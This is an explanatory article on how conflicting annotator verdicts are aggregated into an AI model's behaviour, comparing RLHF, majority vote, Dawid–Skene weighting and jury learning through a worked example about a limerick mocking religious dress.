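# How conflicting human verdicts on cases are combined into one AI model policy

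## How verdicts on cases become a model's policy

Companies that build AI language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have to decide how those models should respond to requests on which people disagree, such as a request for a joke about a religion. Developers commonly show people a request and a few possible replies, ask what the model ought to do, and use the answers to train or instruct it. The answers often conflict, but the model will still respond in some way every time the request comes in, so the developer needs a procedure for combining them into one pattern of behaviour.

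A *case* is a specific request or situation, and a *verdict* is one person's judgment on whether to allow or refuse it, or their ranking of possible replies. An *aggregation rule*, such as majority vote, combines many people's verdicts into one collective result. The *policy* is what determines the model's behaviour in all cases, including the great majority that nobody has judged.

### Why developers ask about cases

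Developers also write rules for their models. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, starts from broad goals such as helping users and preventing harm. OpenAI concedes there that these goals are "too broad to dictate specific actions" when they conflict, as they do when a user wants help hurting someone. More detailed rules reduce this problem but do not remove it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) compares the document to a written constitution, which cannot anticipate every case and so needs rulings on particular ones. OpenAI revised the Spec again in October 2026, and *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* puts more weight on good judgment in situations that a model's instructions do not explicitly address.

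People find it much easier to judge an example than to write the rule behind it. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace this to tacit knowledge, since people can recognise acceptable behaviour without being able to state formally what makes it acceptable. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey that took advantage of this by having about 1,000 people rank four candidate replies to each of several requests, so they didn't have to read and comment on the whole Spec.

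People may agree on what to do in a particular situation while still disagreeing about the general principle or what its words mean. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes a group of researchers who favour cases for this reason. However, *PolicyCraft* (2024) points out that people often propose a policy with one scenario in mind and do not always discuss what it would do in others.

A developer who has collected verdicts still needs a way to apply them to cases that nobody judged. One option is to have the AI system look up past cases. *Case Repositories* (2023) proposes storing each case with a judgment of which replies suit it, so that the system can adapt these precedents to a new case. The more common option is to train a model on the verdicts. *Case Law Grounding* (2023) treats this as another way of deciding by cases, with the labelled examples serving as precedents do in a court.

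### From verdicts to behaviour

The people who give the verdicts are usually *annotators*, whom a developer pays or invites to judge examples for training or testing a model. The standard way to use their verdicts is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, break into three stages:

1. Annotators see two replies to the same prompt (the user's request) and pick the one they prefer.
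2. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict those picks. It takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single number, the reward.
3. The developer adjusts the language model so that its replies earn high rewards.

Stage 2 usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which converts the gap between two rewards into the probability that an annotator prefers reply A to reply B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

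Suppose 75 of 100 annotators prefer A. The gap that reproduces this split is ln 3, or about 1.1.

Stage 3 balances two aims: raise the reward, and keep the model close to what it was before. In the ideal case, as Halpern and colleagues set out, the new probability of each reply *y* is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

where π_base is the old probability and β sets how hard the training pushes. If A and B started out equally likely, β = 1 gives odds of 3 to 1, which mirrors the annotators. With β = 3 the odds become 27 to 1, and the model gives reply B, the choice of a quarter of the annotators, less than 4% of the time. The annotators have no say in β.

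Developers can combine conflicting verdicts before or during training. Many settle each comparison by majority vote before training starts. Others train on every individual pick and reconcile them by fitting one score per reply. Under ideal conditions, this ranks replies just as the Borda count does, an old voting rule that scores each option by how often people prefer it to the others. Developers who use public data may not have this choice because, according to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), the major public preference datasets hold either one annotator's label or a single consensus label for each example. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that the aggregation step determines which interpretations of a contested case remain available to the learning system.

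The form of the question also affects what a developer can learn about disagreement. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three options, a, b and c. In one population, all six possible rankings are equally common. In another, half the people rank a first, b second and c last, and the other half rank them in the reverse order. Every pairwise comparison comes out 50–50 in both populations, so a developer who collected only pairwise comparisons could not tell scattered views from two opposed camps. Asking for first choices would distinguish them, because a third of the first population and nobody in the second would choose b.

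The reward model must also generalise from judged replies to new replies, from selected prompts to new prompts, and from the sampled annotators to the wider population of users, as Halpern and colleagues explain. OpenAI acknowledges that training can never cover all possible behaviours, and that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. Two developers could therefore apply the same aggregation rule to the same verdicts and still end up with different policies.

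### Why verdicts conflict

Some disagreement should be excluded from the vote because it does not reflect what anyone wants. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) distinguish three sources of disagreement: slips, unclear instructions and differences in values. They looked for all three in DICES, a set of 350 chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by 123 people. They fitted a small, readable model for each annotator to predict that person's ratings from the conversation's content, and compared these models with one another and with a model of the expert labels.

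Some annotators mistakenly marked a conversation unsafe because the *user* had behaved badly, even when the chatbot's reply, which they were supposed to rate, was fine. Better training and quality control can fix this kind of mistake.

Unclear instructions produced a different pattern of disagreement. In some conversations, the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. The experts labelled this safe but some annotators did not, and the instructions did not specify whether changing the subject was good enough. In such cases, the developer should rewrite the instructions.

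To study differences of value, Oesterling and colleagues compared demographic groups. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot responded kindly and moved on to Mount Everest. Millennial annotators tended to call this unsafe, while older ones were more likely to accept it. Retraining the annotators would not address this kind of disagreement, because they want different things. The developer has to decide how to accommodate them, and choosing an aggregation rule is one way to do so.

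Unclear instructions and differing values are hard to tell apart, as Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge. Changing the subject appears in both of these examples, once as a gap in the instructions and once as a difference between generations. Anyone who clarifies an instruction that replies should "encourage freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood" has to choose whose understanding of those words counts.

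Slips are easier to isolate, at least in principle, because a developer can ask the same person again, but hardly anyone does. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) cites a count of more than 80,000 papers on language processing, of which 56 report such a repeat test. The omission could matter a good deal. Ghafouri and colleagues point to decades of survey research in which people answer questions they have no opinion on, or make up a preference on the spot. When Ghafouri's team removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority's classification of what was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

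However, an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass every repeat test while answering a different question from a colleague who reads it as "emotionally supportive". An annotator who gives inconsistent answers may be torn between two good considerations, so excluding all such annotators would lose information. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this and suggest giving weight to partly consistent answers instead of discarding them.

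Most of the conflict between verdicts probably remains once slips are removed. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual verdicts behind two datasets of paired replies and found that annotators diverged on about 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Over 75% of these disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or a vague prompt. This is evidence against treating disagreement as error, but it is limited evidence about moral conflict. Length was the most common cause, contributing to 38% of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues classified in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Whether to comply or refuse accounted for 5% and 4%.

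The usual practice is to ignore these distinctions. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on annotation and criticises the habit of treating disagreement as noise and removing it by majority vote or statistical inference. This habit can cost annotators their pay. Harvey and colleagues describe managers who took low agreement as a sign of error, then rejected large numbers of workers and declined to pay them, though the task was more likely at fault.

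### One limerick, 100 people

In a hypothetical case for comparing the methods, a user asks a chatbot for a limerick mocking how a religious group dresses. The developer consults 100 people, who all accept the rule that the chatbot should refuse a request if it both targets a protected group and is meant to demean. They disagree about whether this request meets the two conditions.

The chatbot could refuse, write the limerick as asked (the full answer), or write it with a note that the joke is about clothes and not the people who wear them (the caveated answer). Real systems also have options between refusing and answering in full. OpenAI distinguishes refusal from "safe completion", and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes researchers who used five reply templates, ranging from a warning about content policy to a specific, factual answer.

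| Group | People | Targets a protected group? | Meant to demean? | Verdict | Ranking of replies, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | yes | yes | refuse | refuse, caveated, full |
| 2 | 30 | yes | no | allow | full, caveated, refuse |
| 3 | 30 | no | yes | allow | caveated, full, refuse |
| All | 100 | 70 yes | 70 yes | 40 refuse, 60 allow | first choices: 40 refuse, 30 full, 30 caveated |

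Group 2 thinks the joke is about a religious group but takes it as harmless teasing. Group 3 thinks the joke is meant unkindly but is aimed at clothing, not at believers, so its members would like the note. Sixty people rank refusal last, 40 rank the full answer last, and nobody ranks the caveated answer last.

If all 100 would give the same verdict when asked again, so that none of the verdicts are slips, their disagreement is close to what *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) calls intersubjective disagreement, where each reader may be quite sure what a policy means for a case but the readers still differ. Some of the disagreement may come from missing information. The request doesn't show whether the user means to demean anyone, and the user might belong to the religion in question. Harvey and colleagues have a separate category, "impossibility", for examples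 with too little information to settle the answer.

The developer could make the rule more precise, for example by adding that mocking a group's dress counts as targeting the group, but that would decide the matter against the 30 people in group 3 without a vote.

### Two tests: minority views and consistency

A *minority view* is a verdict held by fewer than half of the people asked. Often, most of the people who hold it belong to one group. Two questions show how a method treats such a view.

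One question is whether dissenters have any influence. They do if changing their verdicts, with everyone else's held fixed, could change the outcome on this case or another. In a 60–40 majority vote between two options, the 40 have no influence, because the result would be the same however they voted, or if they hadn't voted at all.

The other question is how many people get the reply they wanted. In the limerick case, no reply is the first choice of more than 40 people, so any policy that gives every user the same reply leaves at least 60 without their favourite. Last choices are worth counting too, since a reply that is nobody's favourite may still be one that nobody ranks last. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) describes a similar measurement on 368 simulated participants, whose groups drafted rules for AI agents. Each participant scored from 1 to 5 how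 far the final policy represented their perspective, and judged whether it contained the rule they had most wanted.

A person can get the reply they wanted by luck, even if the procedure would have ignored any objection from them, and someone whose verdict has real influence on the policy can still get a reply they disagree with.

*Consistency across cases* means that cases which differ in no relevant way get the same treatment. It comes in three strengths:

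- In the weak form, the same case gets the same reply each time. Even this is not automatic, because a language model draws its replies at random from a set of probabilities.
- In the middle form, irrelevant changes make no difference. A reworded request, or the same candidate replies in another order, should lead to the same result. Ghafouri and colleagues propose checks of this kind for annotators, along with repeat tests, and a developer can run them on a model too.
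- In the strong form, one rule explains all the outcomes.

A model can pass the weak and middle forms but fail the strong one. For example, a chatbot might always refuse to mock nuns' habits and always agree to mock monks' robes, however the user words the request. Its responses are predictable, but no sensible rule explains the difference between them.

The strong form allows a model to treat some mockery differently. OpenAI wants its models to generally comply when users ask to be roasted, despite a default policy against abuse. A roast and the limerick are both mockery, but the target of the roast has asked for it, and a rule can include that distinction and still be applied consistently.

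A group's judgments can be inconsistent even when each member's are consistent. In the limerick case, all 100 people correctly apply the agreed rule, which is to refuse a request only if it targets a protected group and is meant to demean. Seventy people find that the request targets a protected group, and 70 find that it is meant to demean. Under the rule, those two majority findings would mean refusal, but 60 people say allow because each of them finds that only one of the conditions is met.

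## Majority vote: labelling online comments as toxic

Majority vote is the most common, fastest and cheapest way to settle disagreements between annotators, according to *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, 2023). Comment moderation is a large-scale example. Websites use classifiers (models that sort text into categories) to find toxic comments, roughly those rude or hateful enough to drive people out of a conversation.

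Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, set out the usual procedure:

1. Several annotators judge each comment under written guidelines.
2. The developer combines their verdicts into one label, typically the most common verdict.
3. The developer trains a classifier on these labels.
4. The developer tests it on comments held back from training, by comparing its predictions with their labels.

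A popular dataset from Jigsaw, a Google unit, has 1.8 million comments, each labelled by 4 to 10 annotators. Jigsaw sent the most uncertain comments to more annotators.

Step 2 labels a comment toxic whether six of its ten annotators called it toxic or all ten did. The labels in step 4 don't record the minority's votes either, so a classifier that always matches the majority gets a perfect score, however many annotators disagreed.

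### Condorcet's argument

The best argument for majority vote is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and that each voter independently has the same chance of being right, above one half. Then a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its reliability rises towards certainty as the group grows. For five raters who are each right 70% of the time, the chance that at least three are right is

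$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.7^{k}\,0.3^{5-k} \approx 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 \approx 0.84$$

With 25 such raters it is about 98%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares their votes to repeated tosses of a coin biased towards the truth.

Annotators who never speak to each other may still not be independent, because they can make the same mistake for the same reason. If none of the five knows that a word is friendly slang in the community where someone posted it, their five verdicts are worth little more than one. The competence condition can also fail. People who judge well in general may be wrong more often than right on some confusing type of case, and taking a majority vote then makes errors more likely. If five independent raters are each right only 40% of the time, their majority is right about 32% of the time.

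The theorem also assumes that the question being voted on has a correct answer. Dietrich and Spiekermann call this its "main metaphysical assumption" in their book chapter *Jury Theorems*. There is clearly a correct answer to whether a photograph contains a cat, but there may not be one to whether a limerick about religious dress is acceptable, at least if people who understand the request equally well still want different things.

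If the "correct" label is defined as whatever most of the population would say, the theorem still holds, but it means only that a bigger panel reports the majority view more reliably. It is no longer a reason to let the majority view decide.

May's theorem, from the theory of voting, supports majority rule without relying on such a fact. Between two options, majority rule is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, lets one extra vote break a tie and never makes an option do worse because someone switched to it. This is a good case for majority vote on a single yes-or-no question, but it doesn't address what happens when the same people lose every time.

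### The limerick before a panel of five

If the developer asks all 100 people about the limerick, "allow" wins 60–40. Suppose the same 40 people take the stricter view whenever a joke touches on religion. They lose every such case. If a different 40 objected each time, everyone would lose some cases and win most.

Developers rarely ask 100 people about each case, though. The figures below are for panels drawn at random from a large population with the same 60–40 split.

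| Panel size | Panel returns "allow" | Two panels disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 48% |
| 5 | 68% | 43% |
| 25 | 85% | 26% |
| 101 | 98% | 4% |

With panels of five, a developer who submitted the same request twice would get opposite labels about 43% of the time. Two requests that differ only in wording could easily get opposite labels too, which fails the middle form of consistency. The minority view wins on 32% of the panels, but only because of who happens to be picked. Larger panels fix the inconsistency, but they also remove the minority's chance of winning.

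A classifier smooths out some of this noise. If it trains on thousands of similar requests, 68% of them labelled "allow", it will probably learn to allow the whole type. The policy is then more consistent than its training labels, and the 40 again lose every time. But the test labels are still noisy, so a classifier that always followed the true majority would be marked wrong on about a third of these cases.

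How much this matters depends on how often people disagree. In *STABLEVAL* (2026), Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues studied the same problem when people's verdicts are used to rank AI systems. They prove that majority vote can't be perfectly stable if a single vote decides even one result, because leaving out that annotator may change the ranking. On MT-Bench, a set of judgments about chatbot answers, annotators were unanimous on only 16.6% of responses, and majority vote gave the least stable rankings of the three methods tested. On ConvAbuse, where annotators rated abuse in conversations and were unanimous on 78.4%, all three methods gave the same ranking every time.

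Oesterling and colleagues had five language models judge part of BeaverTails, a widely used safety dataset, and each pair of models disagreed on 10–20% of the samples. From this they roughly estimate that relabelling the dataset with different people could change 3,000 to 6,000 labels. They are extrapolating from models to humans, who disagreed more in earlier research.

### Weighting annotators by reliability

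Some annotators are careless, and a plain majority counts them the same as everyone else. Dawid and Skene published a remedy in 1979 that estimates the true labels and each annotator's reliability together. In the version that Bonagiri and colleagues describe, it works like this for toxic comments:

1. Take each comment's majority label as a first guess at its true label.
2. For each annotator, estimate how often they say "toxic" when the true label is toxic, and how often they say it when it isn't.
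3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each comment is toxic, so that verdicts from apparently reliable people count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle, then keep the more probable label.

Step 3 is Bayes' rule. The probability that the true label is *c*, given the verdicts *y*, is proportional to

$$\mu_c \prod_{r} \pi_r(c, y_r)$$

where μ_c is the share of all comments with label *c*, and π_r(c, y_r) is the probability that annotator *r* gives verdict y_r when *c* is true.

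Now suppose the 100 people judge 200 requests. They vote unanimously to refuse 100 and to allow 50. The other 50 resemble the limerick and split 60–40, with the same 40 people saying "refuse" each time. Step 1 labels those 50 "allow", which makes 100 "allow" cases. The 40 said "refuse" in half of these, so step 2 gives them a 50% error rate on "allow" cases. The other 60 look almost flawless. Suppose also that occasional slips make every other error rate 1%.

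Suppose a panel of five then judges a new limerick, and three of its members come from the 40. A simple majority would refuse, 3–2. Under Dawid–Skene, the likelihood of these votes is 0.5³ × 0.99² ≈ 0.12 if the true label is "allow" and 0.99³ × 0.01² ≈ 0.0001 if it is "refuse", so "allow" wins by more than 1,000 to 1. Even if four of the five come from the 40, "allow" wins by about 6 to 1. "Refuse" wins only when all five do, which happens on 1% of panels. Two panels now disagree about 2% of the time, instead of 43% under simple majority, because the method treats the minority's objection as a sign that the people who hold it are unreliable raters.

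It does so because it assumes each case has one true label, so it can only treat a person who dissents consistently and in good faith as unreliable. It also assumes that annotators err independently given the true label, which is false of 40 people who share a view. Bonagiri and colleagues warn that models of this kind, including their own, could obscure genuine minority perspectives.

Dawid–Skene works well when there is a correct label to recover. In simulations by Bonagiri's team with up to 40% of the annotators adversarial, it recovered the true labels with the least error, while majority vote got much worse. Discounting those annotators was right in the simulations, but verdicts alone can't establish whether a dissenting 40% of real annotators are saboteurs or people with a different view of religious jokes. Munir and colleagues point out that the outliers such methods filter out are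 sometimes what frontline workers consider most important.

### Counting the dissenters

In 2021, Gordon and colleagues worked out how toxicity classifiers would score if the test counted every annotator's settled opinion. To separate opinions from slips, they define a person's *primary label* as the verdict that person would give most often if they judged the same comment repeatedly with no memory of earlier answers. If any one verdict has probability *p* of differing from the primary label, two verdicts by the same person on the same comment differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), so one can calculate *p* from how often people contradict themselves.

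The Jigsaw data contain 100,696 repeated judgments that make this possible. On comments that split annotators about 6–4, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which gives a *p* of 17.6%. For a comment with six "toxic" verdicts and four "non-toxic", Gordon and colleagues estimate that 54% of the verdicts are settled opinions that it is toxic, 28% are settled opinions that it isn't, and 18% are slips. The "non-toxic" share falls from 40% of all verdicts to about a third of the settled ones. Slips therefore account for some of the dissent on such comments, but most of it is settled opinion.

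The main measure Gordon's team used is ROC AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and the maximum is 1. The best published result on Jigsaw's task was 0.95. Gordon's team imagined a classifier that always predicts the majority label. It would score 1 on the usual test, but it scored 0.73 against people's primary labels. A real classifier they trained scored 0.97 on the usual test and 0.73 against primary labels.

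The imaginary classifier also caught only 49% of the "toxic" verdicts that people would stand by. The rest were minority views on comments that most annotators found acceptable, so a site that followed the majority perfectly would leave those comments up.

The same correction barely changes accuracy on tasks with a clear answer. A model that always predicts the majority label still gets 99.7% accuracy at identifying which sense of a word a sentence uses, but 62.6% at judging whether news articles are credible.

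The 0.73 is a less firm limit than Gordon and colleagues suggest. Their imaginary classifier answers only yes or no, but ROC AUC measures how well a classifier ranks comments, so one whose scores tracked the share of people who object could score above 0.73 (training on that spread of verdicts is a separate method, discussed later). The result also depends on how one estimates slips. A second technique, which needs no repeated judgments, gave 0.81. When the team checked their correction on comments that the same people had judged at least three times, it moved the score only about a third of the way towards the value it should have reached. But a large gap remains on either estimate, and it doesn't appear where people agree.

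### What majority vote does to a language model

Those results concern how to grade a classifier. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, tested whether the aggregation rule changes the behaviour of a model trained on the labels. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated five chatbot replies to gender-related prompts on a five-point scale for toxicity and four other qualities, giving 27,375 ratings in total. Each reply had about three raters on average, and raters disagreed on 85% of replies.

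The team then built five training sets from the same toxicity ratings and used each to train seven language models. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the toxicity of their outputs, and its scores agreed with human experts' 85% of the time.

| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
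| Use one rater per reply | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous replies | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority vote did. Majority vote barely improved on using one person's rating, which is roughly what we would expect from the panel arithmetic with three raters per reply.

Part of the gap may come from the amount of training data, since keeping every rating yields more examples and requiring unanimity discards most replies. But averaging, like majority vote, leaves one label per reply, and it did nearly as well as keeping every rating. Unlike a majority label, an average changes when one of three raters finds a reply very toxic.

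Ali and colleagues also varied whose ratings they used. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. That is less than half the difference between majority vote and keeping every rating, so for toxicity the choice of rule mattered more than this choice of raters. Neither comparison shows that minorities got what they wanted, because lower toxicity suits people who object to a reply but does not benefit those who thought it harmless.

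Oesterling and colleagues looked for the standards that majority voting loses. Besides their models of individual DICES annotators, they fitted a model to each demographic group's majority label and another to the overall majority label, then compared the models' rules. Most groups had rules that marked as unsafe some conversations that the overall majority called safe, and a model trained on the overall majority labels would never learn those rules. Groups can differ over details such as a chatbot's suggestion of tea for a cough, which college-educated annotators treated as unsafe medical advice and those with less schooling accepted.

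The groups whose rules were closest to the overall majority's were Gen Z, college graduates, women and white people, each the largest group in its category. This complicates a claim in the review by Munir and colleagues that majority voting typically defaults to a Western, white, male perspective. In DICES, majority voting favoured the groups with the most annotators, and women outnumbered men.

Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the smaller groups' distinctive rules to the majority's model. These rules can only mark a conversation as more unsafe, so they help only minorities that want more caution. In the limerick case, the model would refuse, as the 40 want, overruling the 60. Each group's rules also come from a majority vote within that group, which still ignores dissenters. Jury learning avoids this by modelling every annotator separately.

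### The case for keeping one label

A developer who prefers majority labels can reply that clearer guidelines remove some disagreement. For example, an extra sentence in the DICES guidelines could have settled whether the chatbot may ask a follow-up question about a harmful topic, which some annotators marked unsafe and the experts called safe. But Gordon and colleagues cite a study in which defining hate speech for annotators barely raised their agreement, and another in which moderators of the same Reddit forum disagreed on 29% of removed posts. Discussion may achieve more than definitions. Munir and colleagues report that disagreement over hate speech in conflict zones can reach 71%, and that resolving it took deliberation among local experts.

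The developer can also point out that a website must either remove a comment or leave it up. With two options, the majority's choice satisfies the most people on any single case, and always refusing the limerick would disappoint 60 people instead of 40. Gordon and colleagues agree that predicting the majority label is the best a classifier can do on one comment, but they object to hiding how many people disagree with that label.

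Having one label per comment also lets an outsider audit the classifier by comparing each decision with its label and counting the errors, and another team can repeat the test. Munir and colleagues found that many AI teams resist more varied annotators because they fear that subjectivity will make results harder to reproduce. But the audit checks only whether the classifier matches the labels, not whether a label came from a 3–2 or a 5–0 vote, or whether the labels are consistent with a single rule, a problem that courts have long faced with majority verdicts.

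Publishing the vote counts beside the labels would fix the first of these with almost no extra work. Cabitza and colleagues also describe the qualified majority, which accepts a label only when the margin is overwhelming or statistically significant. A 3–2 vote on the limerick would not pass, and the developer would have to ask more people. Some researchers have raised their classifiers' test scores by dropping such cases from the dataset, but Gordon and colleagues object that contested comments will still turn up once the classifier is in use.

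## Jury learning: choosing whose verdicts count

When annotators disagree about a comment, the result of a majority vote depends on whom the developer happened to recruit. Jury learning lets the developer choose whose verdicts count. The developer describes a jury, such as six women and six men, and a model predicts how annotators who fit the description would judge each new comment. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method, using toxic comments as the test case.

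### How a predicted jury decides

The team used a public dataset of 107,620 social media comments, each rated by five annotators from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). The 17,280 annotators also gave their gender, race, education, politics and age, and said whether they were parents and whether religion mattered to them. If a rating of 1 or more counts as "toxic", annotators of the same comment disagree 35.9% of the time.

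Most annotators rated only 20 comments, so the system has to predict what they would think of all the others:

1. A language model trained on tweets turns the comment into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for similar comments.
2. The system adds an embedding for each demographic group the annotator belongs to, and another for the individual. The group embeddings pool evidence from all the group's members, and the individual one captures how this person differs from them.
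3. A network of the kind that predicts how a user will rate a film combines these embeddings and outputs the annotator's predicted rating.
4. The developer fills twelve seats by characteristics. One seat might be for any woman, and another for a Black conservative.
5. The system draws 100 random juries that fit the seats, averages the predicted ratings within each jury, and takes the median of the 100 averages. A median of 1 or more means "toxic".

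Taking the median keeps one unusual jury from deciding the outcome. The developer also sees how many juries would have ruled the other way, which shows how secure the verdict is.

Averaging the ratings gives weight to strong feelings. If four jurors rate a comment 4 and the other eight rate it 0, the average is 1.33 and the comment counts as toxic. In the method's yes-or-no version, jurors decide by majority vote, so the same four would be outvoted.

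### How accurate the predictions are

Gordon and colleagues tested the model on 5,000 comments not used in training. Its predictions missed each annotator's rating by 0.61 points on average, against 0.90 for a standard classifier that makes one prediction for everybody. The standard classifier was much less accurate for some groups than for others, with an average error of 0.83 for Asian annotators and 1.12 for Black annotators. The jury model's errors for these groups were 0.62 and 0.65.

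When the team removed the individual embeddings, leaving the model with only each annotator's groups, the error rose to 0.81. Group membership alone therefore gives about a third of the improvement over the standard classifier. The rest depends on information about the individual, although developers usually fill jury seats by group.

The model's errors in predicting individual ratings partly cancel out when its predictions are averaged across a jury. On 550 comments that ten people had rated, the model's average prediction for those ten differed from their actual average by 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the standard classifier.

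A later test was less favourable. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, rebuilt the architecture with a newer text model and compared it with several rivals on five datasets. It often came second, but it did much worse on the toxicity data, the same comments that Gordon's team had used. In that dataset, only 40% of the annotators overlapped between training and testing, compared with at least 85% in the other four. This may explain the drop, because a model that relies on knowing individual annotators is likely to struggle with new ones. If so, the weakness matters most to a developer who wants a jury to include people whose ratings were not in the training data.

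### The juries that moderators chose

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators from Discord, Reddit and Twitch to choose juries for an imaginary platform. Each moderator looked at sample comments and filled twelve seats by gender, race and politics. The 16 juries the team could analyse had 2.9 times the share of non-White people found among the dataset's annotators, who were 74% White for the average comment. The juries also had 31.5 times the share of non-binary people, though from a very small base. Thirteen moderators mentioned diversity, equal representation or fairness as an aim, and ten gave priority to groups that the sample comments targeted.

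When the model used these juries, 13.6% of its decisions on average differed from the standard classifier's. Annotators disagreed more about the comments whose label flipped (46.4% of the time) than about the rest (37.2%).

Some of that 13.6% probably comes from differences between the jury model and the standard classifier rather than from seating. Their predictions differed even in the ten-person test, where nobody had changed the jury. A fairer comparison would run the jury model twice, once with the moderators' seats and once with seats in the dataset's original proportions. The figure also doesn't measure whether the changed decisions were better.

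### Ten seats for the limerick

Suppose the 40 people who want the chatbot to refuse the limerick all belong to the religion it mocks, none of the other 60 do, and the model predicts everyone's verdict correctly. The developer sets up a jury of ten to decide between "allow" and "refuse".

If seats are proportional to each group's share of the 100 people, group 1 gets four, groups 2 and 3 get three each, and the jury allows the limerick by 6 to 4. A developer who thinks the people being mocked should have more say might instead seat six from group 1 and two from each of the others. This jury refuses by 6 to 4, although nobody has changed their mind. The argument is now about how many seats believers should have, which the verdicts on the limerick can't settle.

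Gordon and colleagues provide a tool that shows how much a decision depends on the seating. The *counterfactual jury* is the smallest change of seats that would reverse the outcome. Let $p_k$ be the number of seats that group *k* has now, $p^*_k$ its number in the new jury, $s_k$ its predicted rating, *n* the total number of seats and *t* the threshold. To turn a "non-toxic" verdict into a "toxic" one, the system solves

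$$\min_{p^*} \sum_k (p_k - p^*_k)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_k p^*_k = n, \quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_k p^*_k s_k > t$$

where every $p^*_k$ is a whole number, zero or above. The threshold for toxicity is 1. For the limerick, we can score "refuse" as 1 and "allow" as 0, with a threshold of one half. Starting from 4/3/3, the solution is the 6/2/2 jury, at a cost of 2² + 1² + 1² = 6. A 6/3/1 jury would also refuse after a change of two seats, but it costs 8, because squaring penalises taking both seats from the same group.

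In this case the minority decides the outcome because it has most of the seats, and the 60 who would allow the limerick have no more influence than the 40 had under majority vote. A developer might accept disappointing the larger group if the joke would hurt believers more than a refusal would hurt everyone else, but the developer makes that judgment about the stakes before the jury votes.

### Fixed and changing juries

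A jury with fixed seats is fairly consistent because every request goes to the same mix of people, and taking the median of 100 draws removes most of the chance variation that makes small human panels contradict each other. As with any classifier, rewording a request can still change the result if it changes the predicted ratings.

Gordon and colleagues also propose *conditional juries*, whose seats depend on the comment. In their sample code, six seats are always the same. The other six go to women if a tweet contains "#metoo" and to Black jurors if it contains "#blm". The code checks for "#blm" only if it doesn't find "#metoo", so a tweet with both hashtags gets six extra women and no extra Black jurors. Deleting "#metoo" from that tweet would give the six seats to Black jurors instead.

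The limerick could run into the same problem. Suppose the chatbot uses the 6/2/2 jury whenever a request names a religious group and the 4/3/3 jury otherwise. It would refuse a limerick about how nuns dress but might write one about women in black habits and veils, which fails the middle form of consistency. A model that recognises topics instead of keywords would catch more paraphrases, but it would still need a cutoff for which requests count as being about a religious group.

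Even perfect topic detection would leave the harder question of whether a chatbot should treat similar jokes differently because their targets feel differently about them. Suppose members of one religion resent jokes about their clothes, while members of another enjoy them. If each joke goes to a jury weighted towards its targets, the chatbot refuses the first and writes the second. Both outcomes follow from the rule of deferring to the people being mocked, so the policy can pass the strong form of consistency, but only if the targets' attitude is a relevant difference. That is easy to accept when one person asks to be roasted, and harder when most members of a religion are relaxed about jokes and a few are not.

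### Who controls the seats

One objection to jury learning is that it gives the developer too much power. Gordon and colleagues accept that a developer could deliberately leave out a relevant group, and that a jury of racists would produce a racist classifier. Their tools could even help a developer manipulate the result, because the developer can try many juries before choosing one, and the counterfactual jury shows which seats to change to get a particular result.

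They reply that somebody always decides whose labels count, and that majority vote hides this decision in how annotators are recruited. They want organisations to publish the make-up of their juries and let the public experiment with alternatives. They compare this to the Batson challenge in American courts, in which one side objects that the other has removed a juror on forbidden grounds. Publishing a jury's make-up would expose rigging, at least to people who already know what a fair jury looks like.

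*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) extends the idea to tests of AI systems in general. Each juror *j* scores the system's reply *y* to a request *x*, and a "welfare function" *w* combines the scores:

$$w(x, y) = w\big(j_1(x, y), \ldots, j_n(x, y)\big)$$

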